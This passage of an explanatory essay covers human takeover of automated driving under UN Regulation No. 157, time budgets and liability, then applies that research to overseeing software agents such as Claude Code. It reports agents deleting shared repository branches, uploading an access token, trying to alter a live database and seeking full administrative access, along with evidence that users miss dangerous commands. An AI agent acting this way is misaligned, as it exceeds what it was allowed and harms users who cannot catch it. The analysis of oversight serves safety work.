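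These crashes show that a monitoring system can fail at its basic task of detecting when the driver looks away. Researchers can't tell from them how many crashes such systems prevent; they would have to compare crashes per mile among similar drivers with different kinds of monitoring. The Philadelphia crash also shows why monitoring gaze is not enough, because a drunk driver may be unfit to take over even while looking straight ahead.

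The NTSB recommended better detection of distraction, changes to BlueCruise to limit speeding and improve drivers' attention, and stronger federal standards for partial automation. It also called for requirements on crash data recording and automatic crash notification. The NTSB (2026) wrote to the US transport secretary that no federal rule required these cars to record the relevant data, and that manufacturers were not sufficiently aware of crashes they had to report to NHTSA. Official figures may therefore miss some crashes in supervised cars, and they also leave out the distance people drove with the automation on.

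## Cars that ask the driver to take over: rules and time budgets

Under United Nations rules, a Level 3 car normally has to wait at least 10 seconds after a takeover request before it begins to stop on its own. Most drivers in experiments took over much sooner. The car also has to handle sudden hazards itself, which the Level 2 cars in Williston, Culver City and San Antonio failed to do. Even so, Mercedes-Benz and BMW left Level 3 out of their revised flagship models in 2026, after few customers showed interest.

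### From the request to a stop

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car within its lane and control its speed for long periods without driver input. The systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version limited them to 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), the UN's vehicle forum adopted an amendment raising the limit to 130 km/h. The amendment took effect in January 2023, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes while bringing itself to a stop.

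The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". When the car has to issue one depends on the reason.

| Reason for the request | Example | When the car must issue it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned event | A motorway exit | Early enough to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond |
| Unplanned event | Roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings | As soon as the car detects it |
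| System failure | A broken sensor | As soon as the car detects it |
| Absent driver | Out of the seat for more than a second, or seat belt undone | At once |

The alert must combine a visual signal, including a picture of hands on a steering wheel, with sound, vibration or both. If the driver is watching a film on the car's screen, the film stops. Within 4 seconds, the car must make the alert more insistent and add vibration if it hasn't already. These requirements fit the experiments, in which drivers responded more slowly to purely visual requests and more quickly when the screen went blank.

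Meanwhile, the car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it is not allowed to stop unless something such as an obstacle forces it to. The driver can take over by holding the wheel and steering, braking or accelerating. Holding the wheel is enough if the car also detects that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. A glance at the road is sufficient, so a driver can still take control before checking the traffic behind, as some of the Tetris players in Braunschweig did. Once the driver has taken over, the car is not allowed to switch automatically to a form of assistance that keeps steering or controlling the speed, which removes one source of mode confusion.

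If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre no sooner than 10 seconds after the request started. It switches on the hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared, until it stops or the driver takes over. It should stop wherever the risk is lowest, which may be the hard shoulder or, if the car can't get there, its own lane. It then stays there until the driver moves it, and the driver must restart the car before using the system again.

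As an exception, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure, such as a loss of power or braking. The regulation accepts that the car may then be unable to meet all the requirements, but it must still aim to hand control back safely. In this situation, the driver may be the last safeguard.

The car also has to check throughout the drive that the driver could respond. If it hasn't detected at least two separate signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, it must sound or show a distinctive warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car issues a takeover request.

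These limits add up if a driver falls asleep. The car could rely on signs from up to 30 seconds earlier that the driver was available, warn the driver for 15 seconds, and wait another 10 seconds after the takeover request. At 130 km/h, it would travel about 2 kilometres before it began to stop. This delay is acceptable only if the car can drive itself safely throughout.

### Why a sudden hazard cannot wait for the driver

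The table shows how far a car travels if it holds a constant speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. It also gives the forward detection range that the regulation requires of the car's sensors.

| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Braking distance | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total | 201 m | 524 m |
| Minimum forward detection range | 46 m | 150 m |
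| Time to cover the detection range | 2.8 s | 4.2 s |

The car's map shows where a motorway exit is, so the car can issue the request early enough, more than half a kilometre before the exit. But a car travelling at 130 km/h with sensors of the minimum range will reach a stationary lorry 4.2 seconds after detecting it, which is less than half the waiting period.

Waiting for a person to brake would use up most of that distance. A driver who took the average 2.72 seconds to respond would have about 52 metres left. Stopping in that space would require a deceleration of 12.6 metres per second squared, which is more than tyres can provide on a dry road.

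The regulation therefore requires the car to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, at any speed the system is allowed to drive. Its minimum detection ranges assume braking at 5 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, the car needs about 130 metres to stop and must detect obstacles at least about 150 metres ahead. That leaves 20 metres, or roughly half a second, to recognise the obstacle and start braking.

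Longer-range sensors could give the driver more warning of a lorry that has already stopped, but not of one that has yet to cause a problem. A car that cuts in from the next lane was not a hazard 10 seconds earlier. For cut-ins, the regulation says that the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is longer than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed. The requirement applies if the other car keeps a steady, lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Suppose it is doing 80 km/h and the automated car 130 km/h. The difference is 13.9 metres per second, so the automated car has to cope with a cut-in just over 1.5 seconds away. Most people could not look up from a book and brake in that time.

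The car must make an emergency manoeuvre whenever gentler braking would not prevent a collision. It can brake as hard as the vehicle allows, or swerve if that is at least as safe, and it may delay handing over control until the danger has passed. In Tempe, Uber's software instead held back the brakes for a second and relied on the operator.

The regulation requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in full view. At higher speeds, the car only needs ways to reduce the chance of a collision. In situations the regulation doesn't specify, it must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could.

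### Ten seconds and the slow tail

Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in experiments, but some drivers are much slower than average. On the log-normal curve fitted earlier to Gold's steering times, about 1 driver in 800 would not have begun to steer within 10 seconds. In Li's 2018 experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84, according to the 2026 review by Liang and colleagues. On a log-normal curve with that mean and standard deviation, about 1 in 80 of them would take longer than 10 seconds.

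Both figures are extrapolated from small experiments and could be several times too high or too low. They also exclude drivers who never respond, and in Braunschweig even 10 seconds was sometimes too short.

In most of these experiments, a driver who was too slow would have hit something, but under Regulation No. 157 the car should brake with its hazard lights on if the driver doesn't take over in time. The 10 seconds is therefore not a time budget in the sense used for an obstacle ahead. For a planned event at 130 km/h, the full budget is at least 19 seconds, because the car needs about 9 more seconds to stop and the driver can take over at any point before it does.

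A fixed time budget is hard to set because drivers vary so much in how quickly they take over. On Gold's curve, a 7-second budget gives half of the drivers more than 3.5 seconds to spare but is too short for about 2 in 100. A longer budget helps slow drivers, but the car has to issue its requests earlier, with less information about the hazard. More of the requests will then be unnecessary, which gives drivers another reason to ignore them.

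Regulation No. 157 avoids part of this problem by setting a minimum wait. A driver who responds in 2 seconds gets control after 2 seconds. But manufacturers still have to decide how early to request a takeover, and the regulation requires only that the driver have sufficient time.

### Budgets that adapt to the driver

In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) tried to work out how large a buffer a car should add to the takeover time it predicts for its driver. Their simulator experiment had the same design as the Delft study of spare capacity, and its 57 drivers always had a time budget of 7 seconds.

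After each takeover, the drivers used a sliding scale to show how much more or less time they would have liked, up to 10 seconds either way. Nobody crashed, but most wanted more than 7 seconds. The slower they had been to take over, the longer the total budget they preferred:

preferred budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 s

Somebody who took 2 seconds would therefore want about 7.9 seconds in all, and somebody who took 5 would want about 10.4.

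The researchers turned these preferences into a rule. The car adds 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if that time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. The average error between the resulting budgets and what drivers wanted was 13 per cent smaller than with a fixed 7-second budget.

The gain is modest, and the comparison favoured the new rule because its two added amounts came from the same drivers' preferences. Most of those drivers wanted more than 7 seconds, so a fixed budget of 8 or 9 seconds might have done about as well. Oddly, the rule also gives 9.35 seconds to a driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds, but only 8.4 to a slightly slower driver, at 3.1 seconds.

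Liang and colleagues also report that drivers did best when they had 5 to 6 seconds left after taking over. They were more satisfied, braked less sharply and felt less at risk. But the experiment didn't vary this margin separately. Everyone had 7 seconds, so the drivers with 5 seconds left were those who had responded within 2. Quick responders may be better drivers, or they may have faced easier situations, so the result doesn't show that a slow driver given the same margin would be as safe.

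No participant experienced an adaptive time budget, and all of them had to make the same manoeuvre, a lane change around a collision. A real car would also have to rely on imprecise predictions of the takeover time.

The researchers intend the method only for non-urgent situations. At 130 km/h, a car travels 325 metres during a 9-second budget, so adaptive timing could help with a motorway exit or a mapped construction site, but the car would still have to handle a sudden obstacle by itself.

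### Who is responsible during the handover

Regulation No. 157 governs how the car behaves and leaves the driver's duties to national law, so a driver who uses all 10 seconds to take over may still have broken the law.

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow Level 3 driving. Whoever switches the system on is still legally the driver while the car steers. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over without undue delay when the car issues a takeover request. The driver must do the same without a request if obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer work as intended. The Act requires the car to give the driver enough time to take over but doesn't specify how many seconds.

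Compensation follows separate rules. In Germany, the keeper of a car is generally liable for injuries it causes, whoever was at fault, and the driver is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault. An injured person can therefore claim against the keeper without proving whether the human or the software was driving.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of "user-in-charge" for a person who sits at the controls while an authorised car drives itself. That person generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives, although they remain responsible for matters such as insurance. When the car issues a transition demand, the protection lasts until the person takes over or a set period runs out. The car must still deal safely with someone who doesn't respond. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible to the regulator for how the car drives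 itself.

As of 2025, the British government planned to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. Under a 2018 law, insurers pay the victims when a car on an official list causes an accident while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was to blame. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* treats this listing as separate from approval under Regulation No. 157.

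Neither country's rules would have protected the Tempe safety driver, whose job was to watch the road throughout. Both do protect a Level 3 driver who is reading a book when the car makes a mistake. A mistake the driver makes just after taking over is a harder case, because the driver is then in charge of the car but may not yet have checked the mirrors or steadied the steering. A court would have to decide how much to expect of a driver in that state.

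### Which cars offer Level 3 in late 2026

Mercedes introduced its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in 2022 on the S-Class and the electric EQS. Its last version drove at up to 95 km/h, according to heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*. The system reached the United States in late 2023 and, InsideEVs reports, was the first and only certified Level 3 system there. In the US, it worked only at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), in clear daylight and on certain highways in California and Nevada, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. Owners paid for the hardware and then $2,500 a year.

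Mercedes left Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, out of the S-Class it revised in early 2026. Heise says too few customers wanted a system that had a low top speed and many restrictions and could require them to take over within seconds. BMW then dropped its Personal Pilot L3 from the 2026 revision of the 7 Series, citing limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. BMW had sold the system, which worked at up to 60 km/h, for 6,000 euros since March 2024.

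Neither company's reported reasons included crashes or drivers who failed to respond. A system limited to 60 km/h is useful mainly in traffic jams, so a buyer can let the car drive for only a small part of each journey.

Both companies are concentrating on supervised systems for now. DeMattia, in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, describes a system that will steer, overtake and take exits at up to 85 mph (137 km/h). The system is more than twice as fast as Drive Pilot was in America, but it is Level 2, so the driver has to supervise it throughout. A separate UN regulation, No. 171, covers this kind of assistance.

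Other manufacturers still plan to sell Level 3 cars:

- General Motors will begin with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*.
- Ford has also chosen 2028, and will limit its system to certain highways, as TimesLIVE's *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (2026) reports.
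- Volkswagen has a permit to test a Level 3 car in Hefei, China, and aims to deliver cars in 2027, according to Lambert (2026), in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*.
- Mercedes is working on a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h), WardsAuto reports, as well as a driverless Level 4 system.

TimesLIVE reports that Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, shelved its Level 3 programme because of high costs, technical difficulties and doubts about whether customers wanted it.

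Level 3 cars could provide better evidence about takeovers than any simulator. Regulation No. 157 requires each car to record every takeover request, the reason for it and whether the car then began a minimal risk manoeuvre. Researchers could use these records to count how often drivers leave a request unanswered. The recorder's clock need only be accurate to within a second, so the records would be poor for measuring takeover times. Access also depends on national law, and the rules on the recorder do not require manufacturers to publish totals. Even complete records from the first models would mostly cover driving in slow traffic.

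### The UN rules adopted in 2026

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first global rules for automated driving systems in general (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules exist as two matching texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. They cover Levels 3 to 5, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*.

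Two texts were necessary because countries belong to different treaties. Under the older treaty, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the newer one, which has no such arrangement. A UN official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected the rules to take effect in January 2027.

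The new framework relies on a safety case, a documented argument that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must support it with tests, have their safety management audited and monitor their cars after sale. For a Level 3 car, a convincing safety case would presumably have to cover the slowest drivers as well as the average one.

In June 2026, Xinhua reported in *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) that China's industry ministry was preparing its own mandatory standards for Levels 3 and 4, with stronger requirements to train users and prevent misuse. Global Times has since reported the release of a mandatory safety standard.

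### Whether to build Level 3 at all

A Level 3 driver has to respond to an alarm, which people do fairly well, instead of watching for rare failures, which they do badly. If the driver doesn't respond, a car that meets Regulation No. 157 stops itself. Level 3 also gives the driver some free time, which Level 2 never really does.

Critics reply that a manufacturer has to solve most of the difficult problems anyway, because a Level 3 car must brake for sudden obstacles, detect its own faults and stop without help. Once it can do all that, involving a person mainly adds a risky handover. Waymo's John Krafcik gave the handover as his reason for abandoning motorway automation that relied on the driver.

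Moving from Level 3 to Level 4 is still a big step, because a Level 4 car has to reach safety on its own even after a severe failure, when a Level 3 car may need its driver. In roadworks or heavy rain, a car without a driver might have to wait on the hard shoulder until conditions improved. Most takeovers in these situations keep the journey going rather than prevent a crash.

The stop itself is the weakest part of the case for Level 3. The regulation allows a car to stop in its own lane if it can't reach anywhere better, and a stationary car on a fast motorway is dangerous. The Honda that the BlueCruise driver hit in San Antonio was stationary in the centre lane. The risk depends on how often drivers fail to respond and how often the car can reach the hard shoulder, and simulator experiments can't measure either.

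Mercedes and BMW now offer private buyers supervised driving in place of Level 3, though Mercedes is still developing Level 4. Supervised driving suits customers who want automation at full motorway speed, and it costs less to build. It also makes the driver responsible again for noticing what the car has missed.

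## Whether the driving evidence applies to other fast automated systems

People also supervise automated systems that act faster than anyone can read. One example is a software agent, a program that carries out a task by itself through actions such as running commands, editing files and sending data to other computers. Its makers may count on the user to stop it before it does damage, as Uber counted on its operators. The research on drivers is a good guide to whether the user will notice a problem, but its figures in seconds apply much less well to software agents.

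### What a rescue requires

A human fallback prevents harm only if the person notices that the automation needs help, or an alert calls them. They must then understand the situation in time and still have an effective action left. As a formula,

chance of rescue = chance of noticing × chance, given noticing, that response time plus manoeuvre time fits the time available

Noticing here means realising that one has to act. The drivers on the Swedish test track who watched the obstacle and waited for the car to avoid it had not noticed in this sense. The later people notice, the less time they have left and the less likely they are to act in time.

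The table uses invented figures to compare a person who gets an alert with one who has to monitor without one. Both are assumed to have the same chance of acting in time once they notice a problem.

| Invented figures | Called person | Uncalled monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of noticing | 98% | 40% |
| Chance of acting in time, given noticing | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of rescue | 88% | 36% |
| Chance of rescue with half as many failures to notice | 89% | 63% |
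| Chance of rescue with half as many late responses | 93% | 38% |

When a system alerts someone to take over, the main problem is time, because the person nearly always notices the alert but sometimes acts too late. When someone has to monitor a system without being alerted, noticing the problem matters far more, and extra time helps very little. Level 3 drivers are roughly in the first situation, and Level 2 drivers and safety drivers are roughly in the second.

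### Prompts that appear for harmless actions too

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, traditionally asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. This seems to put the user in the better position, because the agent waits for an answer. With no deadline, the user's chance of acting in time is close to 100 per cent.

A takeover request means that something needs the driver's attention, but a permission prompt appears before harmless commands as well as dangerous ones, so the user still has to pick out the rare bad command. Approving prompts is therefore more like watching for a machine's mistakes than like answering an alarm.

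Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

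The decline resembles the vigilance decrement, but it may have another cause. Each session contained only one dangerous prompt, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session. People who click through prompts fastest reach the fiftieth prompt soonest, so the group that saw the dangerous prompt late may have included more careless people.

The testers were not risking their own work, which may have made them less careful, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was announcing that an automatic check would replace most of the prompts. Even if real users refused three times as often, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

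Evidence from real use is less direct. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so they may have used the two modes for different kinds of task.

Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, up from the 93 per cent given in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue". Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. However, users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but they show that people will object when they have one substantial decision to consider instead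 of a long series of small ones.

Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, which lets users avoid the prompts altogether. Some Autopilot drivers could also avoid reminders by nudging the steering wheel, but the agent's users have an official setting for skipping prompts.

### Watching an agent that doesn't ask

A user who turns off the approval prompts becomes a monitor who gets no request to step in. Anthropic studied this change in early 2026, using records of Claude Code use. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with at least 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40 per cent.

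Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Blockchain News reports that they interrupted about 9 per cent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with about 5 per cent for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* links the extra interruptions to complex tasks and moments when something seems unusual.

This could mean that experienced users monitor well, leaving routine work alone and stepping in when it matters. It could also mean that they give the agent harder tasks. And once the prompts are off, users can only object by interrupting, even to an action they might previously have refused. Like California's disengagement reports, the interruption rate leaves out problems that nobody noticed, so it can't show what share of harmful actions users catch.

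*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted in The Greek Courier, describes "a steady accumulation of trust" but notes that some users may just be adjusting the settings to their taste. Growing trust is reasonable if the agent rarely errs, but the drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track had also reported high trust in their car.

The typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, which a person can easily watch. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. Few people will watch text scroll past for that long, and vigilance research suggests that those who try will miss more as time goes on.

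Even a person who pays perfect attention may not be able to check everything a fast automated system does. Suppose an agent acts every 2 seconds and a person needs 5 seconds to read and judge each action. In a minute, the agent takes 30 actions and the person can check 12 of them, or 40 per cent. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who mostly keeps three or four sessions running in parallel and checks in when he needs to. With four sessions at these assumed rates, he could check only 10 per cent of the actions.

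That 10 per cent would be the upper limit on the user's chance of noticing a single harmful action, unless something made it stand out from the rest. A Level 2 driver, by contrast, has only one car to watch. The agent's command may also have finished before the user has read it, and then he can't stop it even if he notices the harm.

Average takeover times from driving experiments do not show how long an agent's user needs, because judging a command can take much longer than starting to brake or steer, especially if the command's effect depends on files the user has not seen.

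### Pausing, undoing and knowing what to do

A software agent can often wait at a prompt for its user without doing damage, whereas stopping a car in a motorway lane creates a new danger. But some software is also hard to stop safely. An agent that halts halfway through converting a live database could leave it unusable.

People can also undo some of what an agent does. Programmers commonly keep earlier versions of their files, so they can restore one that an agent has damaged, and they have hours or days to notice the mistake rather than seconds. Claude Code's automatic check lets most edits within a project through because the user can review them afterwards.

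Other actions are permanent or nearly so. Anthropic lists incidents in which its agents deleted branches from a shared code repository, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to alter a live database. An engineer can cancel an exposed token but can't be sure that nobody has copied it. The user's last good chance to intervene in actions like these is before the agent acts.

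Operators can also be specialists. A software engineer may understand an agent's work far better than most motorists understand their car, and the professional test drivers in California responded to alerts in under a second on average. But experts also become complacent. The testers who approved about six in seven dangerous commands were professionals, according to Anthropic.

In other respects, the user of a software agent is worse off than a driver. A driver can usually see a stationary lorry or feel the car drift, but a harmful command may look like any other line of text and appear to succeed. Anthropic reports a case in which an employee asked an agent to set up access for reading billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. The automatic check blocked the attempt, but otherwise the employee would have got the access they wanted and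 might not have noticed anything wrong.

A driver who doesn't understand what is happening can still brake. Braking usually helps, and years of driving have made it almost automatic. An agent's user can press a stop key, but that does nothing about data the agent has already sent. The user still has to work out the right response, which might be to cancel a password, restore a backup or warn a customer.

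Taking manual control can even make matters worse. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a 2017 collision involving the US destroyer *John S. McCain*. The ship's new navigation system had been making errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed some safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The notice showing which station was steering was so small that neither of two helmsmen saw it was the wrong station. The ship seemed impossible to steer and hit another vessel, killing ten of the destroyer's crew.

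### Automation research in law

Crootof and her colleagues, who are law professors, wrote about the navy and other cases because lawmakers often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to be involved. A lawmaker sees that the algorithm lacks human judgment and adds a human without asking whether the two will work well together. The professors call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The person's job may then be mainly to watch the system for long periods, which people do badly.

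Their article draws on the same research as the driving literature, including Bainbridge's work on lost skills and later studies of complacency. Meg Leta Jones had already applied Bainbridge's ironies of automation to law, arguing that policymakers must treat people and machines as interdependent, as engineers had learned to do decades before.

Crootof and colleagues also point out that a person can be assigned to an automated system for reasons other than preventing accidents. They list nine roles, including giving reasons for a decision, preserving a job and taking the blame. They argue that if the law requires an alert person at the wheel of an automated truck, everyone should know which of these roles that person has. The rescue formula applies when the role is to prevent harm, but not when it is only to take the blame, since that doesn't require the person to notice anything.

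Ben Green is more critical of oversight rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He thinks they help agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for harm, and he would require an agency to present evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works before it adopts an algorithm.

Much of this scholarship concerns decisions such as benefit claims, criminal sentences and medical treatment, where a reviewer may have minutes or days. It supports the claim that people often fail to notice an automated system's errors, but it offers little evidence on whether they can act within seconds. The two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, are an exception. Crootof and colleagues recount that Boeing had misled the regulator about an automated flight-control system, and that the pilots' training materials did not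 adequately describe it.

The EU's AI Act recognises the problem of overreliance in its human oversight requirement, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must also enable overseers to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias.

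Awareness alone is a weak safeguard if overseers behave like the Swedish test-track drivers, who did little better after a class on the car's limits. The Act also requires that the overseer be able to override the system, or interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". But Article 14 doesn't specify how much time the overseer must have to do either.

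The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which is practical only where the action can wait. The Act allows some exceptions for policing and border control.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies the ways human involvement can fail and argues that UK and EU law focuses on arrangements that may not achieve their aims. It also warns against scapegoating people for failures that are often outside their control, which is the problem Elish calls the moral crumple zone. The term fits an engineer who has to watch four fast agents better than it fits the Tempe operator, because the operator could have looked up at the road.

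### An unreliable person as an extra safeguard

A person who catches only one harmful action in seven is still useful, because they prevent a seventh of the damage that would otherwise get through, as long as the other safeguards stay in place. Waymo's safety drivers did much better than that, by the company's own estimate.

Crootof and her colleagues give the example of MIDAS, an automated system that Michigan used to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud and, if they did not reply, to take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit found that 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong when no person had reviewed them, compared with 44 per cent when somebody had. The reviewers may have seen different kinds of case, so they may not account for the whole difference. An error rate of 44 per cent is still terrible, but it's hard to believe that the people accused would have been better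 off without a reviewer.

How much a person adds depends on whether they catch the errors that the other safeguards miss. If the two fail independently,

chance of harm getting through = chance that the other safeguards fail × (1 − chance of rescue)

Anthropic's experiment allows a test of the assumption of independence. The automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and missed 116. If people's refusals had been unrelated to the check's, testers would have refused about 16 of those 116, but they refused 6. Adding the human decision to the automatic one would therefore have cut missed commands by only about 5 per cent, from 116 to 110. The commands that the check missed were probably also harder for people to recognise as dangerous.

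The testers also made their decisions without software screening the commands first. A user who knows that every command has been screened may look less carefully, as research on complacency would predict. But if the software sends the user only the few commands it can't settle, each prompt is again a sign that something may be wrong. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review an agent's high-stakes changes to live systems, which is a much smaller task than approving every command.

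Using a person as an imperfect safeguard is hardest to justify when designers weaken another safeguard and rely on the person to compensate, as Uber did with automatic braking. A Level 3 car that can stop by itself, by contrast, still has a safeguard if the driver fails to take over.
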